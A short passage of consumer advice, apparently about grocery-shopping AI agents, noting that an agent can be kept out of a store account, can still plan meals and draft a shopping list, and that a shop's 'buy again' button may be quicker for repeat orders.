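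If the consumer can't accept what the login permits, the only choice left is to keep the agent out of that account. An agent without a login could still plan the week's meals and write a shopping list, and the consumer could add the items by hand. For an order that hardly changes from week to week, the shop's own "buy again" button may be quicker than using an agent, with or without a login.
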